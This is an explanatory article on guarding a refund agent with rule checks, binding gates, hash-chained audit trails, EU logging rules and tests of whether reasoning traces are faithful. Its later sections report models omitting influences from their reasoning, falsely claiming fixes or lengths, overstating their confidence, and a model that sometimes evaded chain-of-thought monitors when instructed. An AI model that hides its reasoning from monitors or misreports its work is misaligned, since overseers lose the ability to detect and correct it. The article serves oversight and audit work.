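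Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught 87.26% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. Some rules were too narrow, covering only the sensitive files named in the examples. Others were far too broad. One rule, meant to prevent harmful spills, banned all pouring, which also stopped the robot from watering a plant.

### Adding a judge for the conversation

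AgentSpec's conditions are functions that return true or false, which suits dates and amounts but not questions such as whether the customer asked for a refund. *Think Before You Act* (October 2026) adds a model for those questions. If a call would change records, its system, JevAct, checks the call just before it runs.

The preparation happens in advance. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the policy and writes three things for each tool that changes records:

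1. yes-or-no questions about the policy, the values in the call and the user's wishes
2. a formula that combines the answers into a verdict
3. a Python function that works out facts from the records, such as dates and amounts

During the conversation, the Python function runs and a separate model called Kev answers the questions. Kev returns a probability for each answer rather than text, at an estimated cost of less than a fifth of a cent per task. If the code finds a violation or the formula evaluates to false, the layer discards the call and reports what failed to the agent.

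The formula for cancelling a flight requires, among other things, that the user asked for the cancellation, that no part of the trip has been flown, and that at least one ground for cancelling applies. One for the refund might be:

**order found AND customer asked for refund AND no earlier refund AND (within 30 days OR defect confirmed)**

The "OR" settles the conflict between the shop's two rules by letting a confirmed defect override the 30-day limit. A model that compiles the policy could make that choice without anyone at the shop noticing, so a person should read every formula.

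The threshold needs the same attention, because JevAct counts an answer as "no" only when Kev gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less. If Kev gave a 40% probability that the shop had confirmed the defect, the formula would treat the defect as confirmed. The Python code also counts a crash as "no violation". These settings avoid interrupting good work, but for a 480-dollar payment the shop should reverse them and require a confident "yes".

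The researchers compared agents with and without JevAct on simulated customer service. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each agent solved in all three of its runs:

| Agent | Airline, without | Airline, with | Telecom, without | Telecom, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.0 | 46.0 | 11.4 | 17.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72.0 | 76.0 | 39.5 | 80.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 48.0 | 44.0 | 28.1 | 34.2 |
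| gpt-oss-120b | 42.0 | 50.0 | 28.9 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 74.0 | 76.0 | 57.9 | 81.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68.0 | 66.0 | 53.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | 74.6 | 82.5 |

The airline tasks are closer to the refund case because they involve bookings, changes and cancellations under a policy. There were only 50 tasks, so each is worth two points, and most of the differences are small. On a third test, which had no written policy, all nine agents improved by this measure, but by as little as 0.1 points.

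The telecom gains are larger, probably because of a different check. The main failure in these tasks was giving up too early, so JevAct also stopped agents from handing a customer over before they had tried the required steps on a checklist. The instructions for writing this checklist specify that a condition nobody has discussed is not ruled out, much as an assumption register keeps a fact "not yet obtained" until someone establishes it. However, the gain may depend on the test set-up, because it disappeared when the researchers used a different model to play the customer (a change of −1.8 points, 95% confidence interval −7.9 to +4.4).

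Ordinary code seems to account for much of the improvement on the airline tasks. In a single run with GPT-4.1, success rose from 50% to 68% with the code alone, to 57% with Kev's questions alone, and to 72% with both. Sending every call back once for reconsideration left success at 50%. In a later test with three runs per task, sending every call back again did little for GPT-4.1, but it helped gpt-oss-120b as much as the full gate did. That agent may have benefited more from the chance to reconsider than from the gate's verdicts.

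JevAct still lets many mistakes through. The researchers labelled 260 calls from the airline tasks and found 101 wrong. Kev flagged 32 of the wrong calls and only 2 of the 159 right ones. Of the wrong calls, 42 broke none of the rules that the questions checked, because the questions covered the airline's policy and not exactly what the customer had requested. A refund of the right amount for the wrong order could pass in the same way. The check is valuable because it raises few false alarms, but a shop could not rely on it to catch most errors.

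### Advice and gates

An accurate check may have no effect if the agent can ignore it. An advisory check only adds a warning to the agent's prompt, such as "the defect is unconfirmed", and the agent may still pay. A gate is a checkpoint with a binding verdict, so the payment can't run if the check fails.

Wang (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, separates the two parts of the problem. Let p_d be the chance that a check detects a harmful action, and p_e the chance that the system stops once it has. If every harmful action that isn't stopped goes through, then:

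**chance that a harmful action goes through = 1 − p_d · p_e**

Suppose a checker detects 90% of bad refunds but the agent heeds only 10% of its warnings. Then 91% of bad refunds go through. A perfect checker would lower this only to 90%, while blocking every refund the existing checker flags would lower it to 10%.

Wang tested this in simulations where a harmful step had entered the agent's plan. The agent's own model reviewed each plan, and the system either only logged its warnings or treated them as binding and ended the run. Across a mix of open-weight and closed models, the harmful goal succeeded in 48.3% of runs with logging and 10.8% with binding warnings. For the five closed models, the rates fell from 26–58% to 0–2%. Binding warnings also halted 4 of 250 runs on harmless tasks, in each case because the plan contained cautious wording such as a reminder to verify permission.

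This is good evidence that the same warnings prevent far more harm when they are binding. Wang also claims that p_e is close to zero by default, but the results don't support that. With p_e near zero, the formula puts the success rate of harmful steps near 100%, but the observed rate was 48.3%. Wang estimates p_d at about 0.71, which makes p_e about 0.73. Even if the agent had three independent chances to stop, p_e would be about 0.30. Wang attributes the difference to agents that stopped on their own. Some of the harmful steps may also have failed for unrelated reasons, in which case the formula doesn't describe the experiment well.

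The claim about software frameworks is also too broad. Wang read the code of AutoGen 0.2.38 and LangChain 0.2.16, two toolkits for building agents, and found several ways to end a run, but none that depended on a critic's safety verdict. A developer could add one with custom code. The experiments used Wang's re-creations of the two toolkits' loops rather than the toolkits themselves. Binding warnings reduced the success rate of harmful steps from 74% to 24% in the AutoGen re-creation and from 83% to 31% in the LangChain one.

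Both versions are old, and Wang's conclusion that no deployed framework has a binding check doesn't hold for current software. AgentSpec had already extended a later version of LangChain with rules that can stop an agent. LangChain's current documentation describes a built-in component that requires human approval before sensitive operations such as financial transactions. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes checks that block a request, checks on the values in a tool call, and a pause for approval before side effects such as cancellations. The component in NVIDIA's *agent middleware* documentation can replace a model's message with one that contains no tool calls, which ends the run. Developers still have to switch these features on and decide what they cover, so an agent built without them may well be able to continue after any warning.

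A gate also needs a verdict that software can read. On a larger set of 200 tasks, harmful steps still succeeded in 31.7% of runs with Grok-4.3 after Wang made the warnings binding. In most of the Grok-4.3 runs, the program did not recognise any warning in the model's prose. The simplest remedy is to require a fixed format, such as "pass" or "fail", and count anything else as a failure.

A second model can also interpret a reviewer's unclear verdicts. In a test with artificial examples, a keyword list let through 15.0% of harmful steps, a small model with suitable instructions 2.63%, and the same model after training 0.71%. But when the reviewer's comments went beyond the task, the trained model also stopped every harmless run.

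JevAct falls between advice and a gate because it discards failed calls only a limited number of times. After two revisions, the agent's next proposal goes ahead without another check. This limit prevents endless loops and may do little harm in a booking test, but a refund agent with the same setting could eventually make the payment that the gate had been blocking.

### What happens after a failed check

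Blocking the payment leaves the customer waiting, so the layer needs a next step. The right one depends on why the check failed:

| Response | When it fits | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Revise | The agent already has what it needs to fix the error | The call gives 840 dollars and the order record gives 480 |
| Ask | A fact is missing and someone can supply it | The customer hasn't sent a photo of the defect |
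| Refuse | Confirmed facts rule the action out | The order is 35 days old, and an inspection shows that the product works |
| Undo | An earlier step has left the records wrong | The agent marked the order "refunded" before the gate blocked the payment |
| Pass to a person | The policy gives no answer, or the retries have run out | The defect is confirmed and the two rules conflict |

Each AgentSpec rule specifies the response in advance. *Think Before You Act* lets the agent choose whether to correct the call, ask the user for missing information or explain why it can't help. After a second failure, the layer tells the agent to reply to the user instead of calling the tool again. The shop could combine the two approaches by letting the agent correct a wrong amount itself but sending every conflict between policies to a manager.

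Undoing is sometimes necessary because a check beforehand can't foresee everything that happens while an action runs. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* tested this with simulated robots over 1,000 randomised trials. Its governance layer intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions, and the other systems with policy checks filtered actions equally well before they started. But when conditions changed during a run, the layer detected 61.3% of the violations and the others detected none. Unsafe actions continued in 22.2% of cases, compared with 100% without the layer, and 90.7% of recoveries succeeded. These results are from simulation, and a real robot can't undo some kinds of damage, such as a broken glass.

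The shop can't easily recover a payment, so the refund agent should send payments last, after the steps it can reverse. If the gate then blocks the payment, the layer only has to correct the order's status and withdraw any message that promised a refund.

Retries need a limit for a reason besides cost. A checker that sometimes misses errors gets another chance to miss one each time the agent tries again. Suppose each bad proposal has a 10% chance of passing, independently of the others. If the agent makes up to n bad proposals, then:

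**chance that one gets through = 1 − 0.9ⁿ**

One attempt gives a 10% chance, three give 27% and ten give 65%. Many retries may also add little. In the single airline run with GPT-4.1, the success rate was 68% with one revision allowed and 72% with two, a difference of two tasks. One or two retries seem a sensible limit for the refund, and only when the agent has something new to work with, such as a corrected amount or a photo.

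What the layer does at the limit should depend on whether the output is text or an action. When *Logical AI OS* can't repair a reply, its conservative strategy is to send the original, which is reasonable if the only fault is that the reply is 60 words too long. With a blocked payment, sending the original would mean making the payment, so the layer must withhold it. It can then refuse the refund or pass the case to a manager.

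An agent could also pass cases on too easily, such as by sending the manager every customer who hasn't yet provided a photo. A check like JevAct's can return such a case once and list the remaining steps. The shop needs to test that check on its own cases first, because the researchers switched it off for the airline tasks after it flagged 26% of the handovers in conversations that had otherwise gone well.

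## Keeping a record that others can audit

A customer may dispute a refund decision months later, after the shop has changed the model, the prompt and the policy. The manager who approved the payment may have left. The audit trail therefore has to contain enough for an outsider to work out what happened without relying on anyone's memory.

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a hypothetical bank whose assistant recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later find unsuitable. Investigators need to know which version of the model gave the advice, which prompt and settings it used, and who approved its release. In many companies this information is scattered across configuration files, engineering tools and email threads.

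### From questions to fields

An auditor's questions largely determine which fields the record needs:

| Question | Fields that answer it |
|---|---|
| What did the system see? | The request, the records it looked up, and the versions of the model, prompt and settings |
| Which rule applied? | The policy version, the matching rules and any conflict between them |
| What did it assume? | Each unconfirmed item in the assumption register |
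| Who approved the decision? | The person, their authority, the time and their reason |
| What did it do? | The verdict of the check, the tool call with its values, and the result |
| What changed afterwards? | Later entries that correct or reverse this one |

Versions are easy to leave out of the record because they seem obvious at the time. But if the shop tightens its refund policy in December, an auditor who sees only the new policy may conclude that in October the agent broke a rule that didn't exist yet.

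The record also needs a separate field for the approver's authority. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that an organisational chart doesn't prove that anyone oversaw a system. The association recommends evidence that includes the reviewer's name, what they are allowed to decide, and what triggers their involvement.

### One complete entry

Suppose the customer has sent a photo of a cracked screen. An employee has accepted it as proof of a defect, a manager has approved the refund, and the payment has gone out. The entry might look like this, with invented values:

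| Field | Content | Supplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Entry and time | 1042, 2026-10-06T14:32:08Z | Software |
| Case | Order 5518, refund request 771 | Software |
| Model and settings | refund-model-2026-08, settings 4 | Software |
| Prompt and rules | Prompt 12, rule set 31 | Software |
| Policy | Refund policy 7 | Software |
| Inputs | Pointers to the customer's message, order record, payment record and photo | Software |
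| Facts from the records | Order 35 days old, 480 dollars paid, no earlier refund | Software |
| Claim | "The product is defective" | Customer |
| Proof of the defect | Employee 14 accepted the photo | Employee |
| Conflict | 30-day limit against the duty to refund defective products, with no ranking in policy 7 | Software |
| Assumption | The photo shows the product from this order | Model |
| Recommendation | Refund, "because the screen is visibly cracked" | Model |
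| Verdict | Hold the payment until a manager decides | Software |
| Approver | Manager 7, limit 1,000 dollars, approved at 14:29:51Z | Software |
| Approver's reason | "A proven defect outweighs the 30-day limit" | Manager |
| Action | issue_refund, order 5518, 480 dollars | Software |
| Result | Payment service accepted the request, reference 90233 | Software |
| Earlier entry corrected | None | Software |
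| Hash of the previous entry | 7be1… | Software |
| Hash of this entry | c04a… | Software |

"Software" means that the program obtained the value or carried out the step itself. The value may still be wrong. The order record may contain the wrong date, and the model's version is only the name that the vendor returned. The program can detect that someone used manager 7's account, but not who that person was.

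The two fields marked "Model" contain claims the model wrote. An auditor should not treat them as findings, and the stated reason may not be what produced the recommendation. If the record mixed these claims with the software's observations, "the photo shows the product from this order" would look as well established as the price.

Suppose the customer returns the product two weeks later and its screen is intact, so the photo must have shown something else. The layer adds an entry that refers to entry 1042 and withdraws the assumption. It leaves entry 1042 unchanged because an auditor needs to see what the shop knew when it paid.

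### How a hash chain reveals tampering

Someone at the shop may want to change an embarrassing entry, and a hash chain makes many such changes detectable. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and even a tiny change to the text gives a completely different code. Both audit designs described below use SHA-256, which produces a 64-character code. Nobody has found two texts with the same SHA-256 code.

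The chain works like this:

1. The layer writes the entry in a fixed format, so that the same content always produces the same text.
2. It joins that text to the previous entry's hash and calculates the hash of the two together.
3. It stores the result with the new entry, and the next entry uses it in turn.
4. To check the trail, an auditor repeats the calculation from the first entry and compares each result with the stored hash.

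If cᵢ is the text of entry i, hᵢ is its hash and ‖ means "joined to", then:

**hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ cᵢ)**

The first entry has no predecessor, so the layer uses an agreed starting value.

If someone changes 480 dollars to 840 in entry 1042, the text no longer matches the entry's hash. If they replace that hash too, it no longer matches the one that entry 1043 used, and each further replacement creates the same problem in the next entry until the end of the trail. But someone who controls the whole file can recalculate every later hash in a moment, and the chain will look intact.

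To prevent this, the shop has to keep a copy of the newest hash where its own staff can't change it, for example by sending it to an outside accountant every evening.

| What happens | Does the chain alone reveal it? | Does an outside copy of the newest hash help? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits or deletes an entry in the middle | Yes | Not needed |
| Someone edits an entry and recalculates all later hashes | No | Yes |
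| Someone deletes the newest entries | No | Yes, if they came before the last copy |
| The layer never logs an event | No | No |
| The layer logs something false | No | No |

Even if a copy goes out every evening, someone could rewrite that day's entries beforehand. Recalculating a plain chain also won't reveal that someone has removed the newest entries, because the remaining ones still match. Ojewale and colleagues' claim that recalculation confirms nobody has altered or truncated the trail is therefore too strong for a plain chain. Their full design allows for digital signatures and outside timestamps, which would help.

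The last two rows need a different remedy. If the agent pays a customer by calling the payment service directly, the layer may have nothing to log. The shop can find such payments by comparing the trail with the payment company's statement, which the agent can't edit. And if manager 7 approved the refund without opening the photo, the chain will still preserve that approval, because it protects what the layer wrote whether or not it was true.

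### A trail for the whole system

Entry 1042 lists policy 7 and prompt 12 but not who approved them. Ojewale and colleagues designed their audit trail mainly for questions like this. It covers everything from the choice of a model through training, testing and release to incidents in use.

The design has three layers, called capture, store and use. In the capture layer, small programs record relevant events as they happen, such as a new release, a change of settings or a blocked answer. People add three kinds of event themselves. An approval authorises something, a waiver permits an exception to the usual controls for a limited time or scope, and an attestation is a formal statement, for instance that the training data was properly licensed. Each includes the person responsible, the reason and what it applies to.

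The store layer keeps the events in a hash chain. In the use layer, an auditor can verify the chain, filter the events, compare versions and export evidence. Events carry shared identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment, so the auditor can list the refund agent's events in order and see whether a prompt change came before or after its approval. An organisation can also set rules for the trail, such as requiring an approval before every release, and use a program to check that the trail follows them.

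The design also covers evidence from other companies. A model vendor may not want to show the shop its internal logs, but it can provide a signed reference to an event, with a version number and hashes. An auditor can then confirm that the two companies' records match without reading the vendor's data.

The researchers built a small Python library to demonstrate the idea. It connects to common training software and web services, and a command-line tool lets managers record approvals without editing the code. For each request to the model, the library stores hashes of the request and response, the time taken and, optionally, a short preview. Its verification function returns the number of events checked and the position of the first mismatch.

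The paper describes the effort and overhead as modest but reports no measurements and no test with auditors. The library shows that such a trail can be built, but the paper doesn't show that it helps anyone find a mistake. Ojewale and colleagues also acknowledge that a trail establishes the order of events but not their causes. If complaints rise after a prompt change, for example, someone still has to investigate whether the prompt was responsible.

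### A trail for each decision

*Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) describes Cognitive Core, a system that records the course of individual decisions in much more detail. It divides a decision into nine types of step, such as retrieving evidence, checking rules and challenging a conclusion. When the model chooses its own path through these steps, the system logs each choice and the stated reason before the step runs, and the output afterwards.

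Writing an entry before the call is useful for payments. If the refund agent writes an entry only on completion and crashes just after calling the payment service, it leaves no record of the call. If it writes one entry before the call and another after it, the shop can notice that the second is missing and check whether the money left.

Cognitive Core also assigns each decision to one of four review tiers. Two tiers let decisions go ahead, and one of these samples 10% of its decisions for later review. The other two tiers suspend decisions. When a decision goes to a person, the system logs each stage of the review, from assignment to approval, rejection or timeout.

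Seck tested the system on 11 appeals against a US health insurer's refusal to approve treatment. The correct answer was to overturn the refusal, uphold it, overturn it in part or send it back because the refusal notice was defective. He compared Cognitive Core with two simpler methods, ReAct, which he implemented as a single prompt, and Plan-and-Solve, which used one prompt to plan and another to decide. The paper's totals don't match its own list of results for each case:

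| System | Correct, as stated | Correct, counted case by case | Wrong answers with no request for review, counted case by case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive Core | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| ReAct | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Plan-and-Solve | 5 | 4 | 7 |

Cognitive Core still did best, but as Seck acknowledges, 11 cases from one field are too few to establish how accurate it is. He also chose the cases to expose the kinds of failure the system was designed to prevent.

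Seck puts more weight on the last column because both of Cognitive Core's wrong answers went to a person before taking effect. However, the simpler methods had no way to request a review, so all their mistakes had to count as silent. Cognitive Core also suspended 7 of the 11 cases, and a random choice of seven would have included both of its errors 38% of the time. The extra steps were also slow. Five demonstration cases took 5 to 11 minutes each, while ReAct took at most a minute per appeal.

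The experiment tested decisions and routing, not the audit trail. The hash chain passed its check in all five demonstrations, but nobody tried to use the record to reconstruct a disputed decision. The paper also gives two different starting values for the chain, 64 zeros in its formula and a phrase in its code, and an auditor has to know which one to use.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk systems. These include AI in certain regulated products (Annex I) and sensitive uses such as hiring and credit scoring (Annex III). An ordinary refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but a shop that used a similar layer to screen job applicants would have to meet the logging requirement.

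The European Commission's official text of *Article 12* requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, monitoring it after sale, and monitoring how it operates in use. The article lists minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

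Providers and deployers must keep the automatic logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets this duty for providers, the companies that develop a system or put it into service under their own name. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets it for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Financial institutions keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires.

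These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which came into force on 27 July 2026, left the wording of all three articles alone but postponed the dates from which they apply:

| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

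A system on the market before its compliance date comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The Commission may limit the duties in Articles 12 and 19 for some products in Annex I where product law gives at least equal protection.

None of the three articles requires a record of the model's reasoning. Seck cites the Act's logging rules, among others, to support a common requirement to record reasoning as it happens, but Article 12 refers only to events. A failed check, a manager's override or a change of model would probably be relevant events. A company can log all of these without storing the model's reasoning, although it may want the reasoning for its own investigations.

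Technical standards should eventually explain what a sufficient log looks like, but they are late. The European Union cites the delay as one reason for postponing the rules, and tells the Commission to have supporting measures ready in time. The AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST calls for records that support oversight and investigation, as Ojewale and colleagues note. It doesn't specify which fields a refund entry needs. Until more specific standards exist, a shop can at least use common formats, such as JSON for entries and RFC 3339 for timestamps, so that an auditor's software can read the log.

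### Privacy and retention

A complete record of refunds contains names, complaints and photos from people's homes. EU data protection law applies to this personal data, so the six-month minimum doesn't justify keeping everything forever. The shop should base the retention period on how long customers can dispute a decision, and keep the records of any case in dispute until it is resolved.

Removing a customer's message from an old entry breaks the hash chain. The usual solution is to keep the message and photo in a separate store and put only a pointer and a hash in the trail. The shop can then delete the photo on schedule without breaking the chain. Ojewale and colleagues recommend a similar separation, with redacted summaries in the trail and stricter access to the full logs.

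A hash can still reveal personal information. Anyone who suspects that an entry refers to a particular email address can hash that address and check whether the hashes match. The layer can prevent this by adding a long random value to the data before hashing it, storing that value with the original data and deleting both together. Cognitive Core replaces personal details with placeholders and keeps a map that lets human reviewers restore them, so the map needs as much protection as the details.

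Eventually the shop has to delete the entries as well. When it deletes the oldest part of the trail, it should keep the hash of the last deleted entry so that an auditor can still verify the rest.

### Access and the cost of reading

The engineers who run the agent should not be able to edit its audit trail, and most employees have no need to read it. Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging each export of evidence, which shows who has looked at what. They also warn that such records can be used to monitor workers. A company could easily use a trail that times every approval to rank its managers.

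Too little access is also a problem. According to IAPP, many medium-sized companies have retention policies but can't prove that the policies cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs. A shop can test this by picking an old refund at random and having someone outside the team reconstruct it from the logs.

Reading the records takes far more effort than storing them. Cognitive Core's demonstration cases took 13 to 19 steps each, so logging each choice and its output separately could produce more than 30 entries for a single case. If the shop handled 1,000 refunds a day and a reviewer needed five minutes for each, reviewing them all would take 83 hours of work a day. A 10% sample would take just over eight hours, but it would miss any particular bad refund nine times out of ten. A recurring fault would have to affect 22 refunds before the sample had a 90% chance of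 including one.

Software should therefore go through every entry first. It can list payments without an approval, approvals above a manager's limit, and refunds that depended on a fact only the model had stated. Entry 1042 would be on the last list, because nobody had checked that the photo showed the right product. The reviewer can read the listed cases in full and take a random sample of the rest, since the searches find only the problems someone thought to look for.

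## Deciding how far to believe the recorded reasoning

Entry 1042 records the model's recommendation to pay and its stated reason, "because the screen is visibly cracked". The hash chain can show whether anyone has changed those words, but not whether the crack influenced the recommendation. The same doubt applies to a full reasoning trace, the text in which a model states its reasoning.

### Complete, faithful and useful

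A trace is complete if it contains all the reasoning the model wrote, with nothing cut or summarised. It is faithful to the degree that it reports what actually determined the output. It is useful if it helps a reader predict what the agent will do or catch a mistake.

A trace can have any one of these properties without the others. Suppose the customer had also threatened to post a bad review, and the auditor finds one of these traces:

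| Trace | Complete | Faithful | Useful for catching the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full text, in which the model credits the cracked screen although the threat tipped the decision | Yes | No | No |
| A one-line summary that correctly gives the cracked screen as the reason, when the photo shows another customer's product | No | Yes | No |
| An excerpt in which the model notes that the label in the photo reads 5581 instead of 5518, then credits the crack although the threat tipped the decision | No | No | Yes |

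The model gives the wrong reason in the third trace, but only that trace would lead the auditor to the wrong order number.

### How researchers test faithfulness

Nobody can directly observe what determined a model's answer, so researchers change the prompt and watch what happens:

1. They ask a question and record the answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint, such as "I think the answer is A".
3. If the model now tends to choose A, the hint influenced it.
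4. They search the trace for any acknowledgement of the hint. If there is none, the trace is unfaithful on that point.

Removing or changing a fact works in the same way.

Evidence in 2025 on whether recorded reasoning can be trusted was mixed, according to *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026). Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that a bias or hint could strongly influence a model's answer, though the model rarely mentioned it. Chen and colleagues reported similar failures in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). But Baker and colleagues found that a monitor, a second model that reads the reasoning traces, caught cheating on coding tasks very reliably. Li and Siegel had mixed results using monitors to detect models that deliberately underperformed.

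Measured faithfulness also depends heavily on the scoring method. In *Lie to Me* (2026), overall faithfulness was 69.7% when scored by one automatic judge and 82.6% when scored by a pipeline that combined text patterns with another model. In every model family tested, models acknowledged social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking rules. This is a concern for the shop because a threat to post a bad review is social pressure.

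Text in a trace can still influence the answer, even if other influences never appear there. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) started with elements that three models included in over 99% of their answers. The researchers then inserted hints into the models' reasoning to make them leave these elements out. After that, the Qwen models included them in fewer than 15% of answers, and DeepSeek-R1 included them in about 26% after extreme hints and 44% after plausible ones.

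Bürger and colleagues show how to put a number on the missing part. Suppose the shop reruns the refund case 100 times with the customer's threat and 100 times without it. The agent recommends a refund in 60 runs with the threat and 45 without. Then:

**smallest share of refunds that the threat influenced = (60 − 45) / 60 = 25%**

Monitorability is how well a reader of the trace can predict a chosen property of the agent's behaviour, in this case whether the threat influenced that behaviour. If the agent gives the threat as a reason in 3 of the 60 refund traces, its acknowledgement rate is 5%. Dividing 5% by 25% gives a monitorability score of 0.2, where 1 is the best possible.

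The 25% is a minimum because the threat may also have contributed in runs that would have ended in a refund anyway. It is also a rough estimate, because with 100 runs of each version, the 15-point gap has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

A model could get a perfect score by saying that every fact in the case influenced it. Adding "list everything that influenced you" to the prompt could therefore improve the score without helping the auditor identify which facts mattered.

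### When a task needs written reasoning

Emmons and colleagues defended the value of traces in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025). They argued that the models in the earlier tests could answer without writing out their reasoning, so a trace might only justify an answer the model had already reached. If a task is too hard to do without written reasoning, the model has to write out its reasoning where a monitor can read it. According to Bürger and colleagues, Emmons and colleagues found perfect or nearly perfect monitorability in their experiments on such tasks.

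Bürger and colleagues then looked for failures on tasks that did require written reasoning. In one test, Qwen3-8B chose between ten thyroid diagnoses using 22 facts about each patient. The researchers removed one fact at a time and sampled up to 2,000 traces for each version of a case. They counted written reasoning as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis when it had to answer immediately.

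Even in these cases, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses, and an entry labelled "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The model almost never gave either as a reason. Another model labelled whether each trace used a fact in its reasoning, and its labels matched the researchers' in 93% to 95% of the cases they checked.

A model may need written reasoning for one part of a task while another fact affects the answer separately. For example, it may need to write out a conversion of laboratory units but take the patient's age into account in a single step. To test this explanation, the researchers took traces that the model had written without the fact, added the fact only once the model had settled on an answer, and measured how far the answer moved. Adding the fact this late had about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine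 entry. Most of the influence must therefore have come through the written reasoning, even though the text didn't reveal it.

This is good evidence against the rule that if a model needs reasoning to complete a task, that reasoning will be readable in its trace. It doesn't refute the results of Emmons and colleagues, whose tasks probably required many consecutive steps devoted to what the monitor was looking for. Bürger and colleagues suspect that traces become reliable under that condition, but did not test this. They studied harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion weights, so the largest current models may behave differently.

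A customer's threat can influence the refund agent's decision without the model having to write about it, so a trace that doesn't mention the threat is weak evidence that the threat had no effect. A plan to get around the payment gate would take several steps and would probably leave more evidence for a monitor to find.

### Reports of finished work

Some claims in a trace are about what the model did rather than why. These are easier to check, and models often get them wrong. In one experiment in *Logical AI OS*, the layer gave a 7-billion-parameter model feedback on which parts of its answers had failed and what the targets were. The model had to fix only those parts and report on each one. It reported 25 as fixed, but 18 of those were not.

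All 25 items came from 27 responses in a single experiment, and items in the same response aren't independent, so 72% is not a general error rate. The model also wrote the report but no answer in 13 of the 27 responses, and in 9 it broke something that had previously passed.

Models also made false claims that nobody had asked for. Of 233 other answers, 29 included a claim about their own length. Twelve of those claims were true, 16 were false and one couldn't be checked. In one case, a model claimed that its answer exceeded the required 501 characters when it had 438. Outsiders can't fully recompute these counts, because the programs that produced them depend on unpublished files.

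Pan, Zhou and Hu (2026), in *Self-Reports Are Not Verification*, tested reports on a larger scale. They used a word game that ranks every guess by how close it is in meaning to a hidden word, so they could check each prediction exactly. With each set of guesses, the model estimated its chance of reaching the top 100:

| Model | Average stated chance | Actual success rate | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
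| Qwen-3 14B | 47.7% | 10.0% | 4.8 times |
| Gemma-4 12B | 75.3% | 12.3% | 6.1 times |
| Ministral-3 14B | 67.9% | 7.3% | 9.3 times |

Gemma was the best of the three at giving higher confidence to better guesses, although its estimates were the furthest from the true rates. A shop could use scores like these to choose which refunds to review first, but it shouldn't read "75%" as a 75% chance of being right.

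The model also wrote a reason after each set of guesses, and the search program passed some of these reasons on to later model calls. In 754 cases, the researchers replaced the passed-on reason with an unrelated one or filler text, or removed it. None of these changes had a detectable effect on the next guesses or their ranks. The experiment can't rule out that the real reason helped slightly, by up to about 250 places in a ranking of more than 79,000.

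Choosing the most successful guesses didn't favour accurate reports either. If a shop keeps whichever prompt gives the best refund decisions, the agent's explanations may not improve as well.

These results come from one game and three fairly small models, and they don't cover reasons written before an action. But in any system, a reason written after a recommendation can't have produced it. This applies to the refund agent if it writes "Refund" before its reason.

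### What the vendor lets the shop read

The shop can examine only the reasoning that its vendor returns. Ansari found that this could be the full text, a summary or just a cryptographic signature, depending on the company. An auditor who has only a signature has no reasoning to assess, and a summary may leave out a remark that would have exposed a mistake. Each entry in the audit trail should therefore record whether it contains full reasoning, a summary or none. Vendors can change what they return, so the shop also needs to check this for each new model.

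The full text of the reasoning may itself become less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September, acknowledges that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no evidence that the model hides messages in ordinary-looking text. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes stronger wording from the model card, "a substantial decrease".

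OpenAI reports that Astra violates safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the findings about evasion come largely from tests in which the model was asked to attempt it. However, a trace with nothing suspicious in it is now weaker evidence that nothing went wrong. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the reasoning.

The design of future models could make this worse. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same parts of the network repeatedly and so allow more computation between written words. Several safety experts worried less about Astra's own reasoning than about other companies taking the technique so far that people can't read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

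OpenAI also monitors all of Astra's tool-using work for outside customers. It describes this system as parallel to its internal one, which covers complete runs, including the reasoning. OpenAI may therefore detect a problem that the shop cannot see, so the shop has reason to ask whether OpenAI would report it.

### What METR could establish from the records

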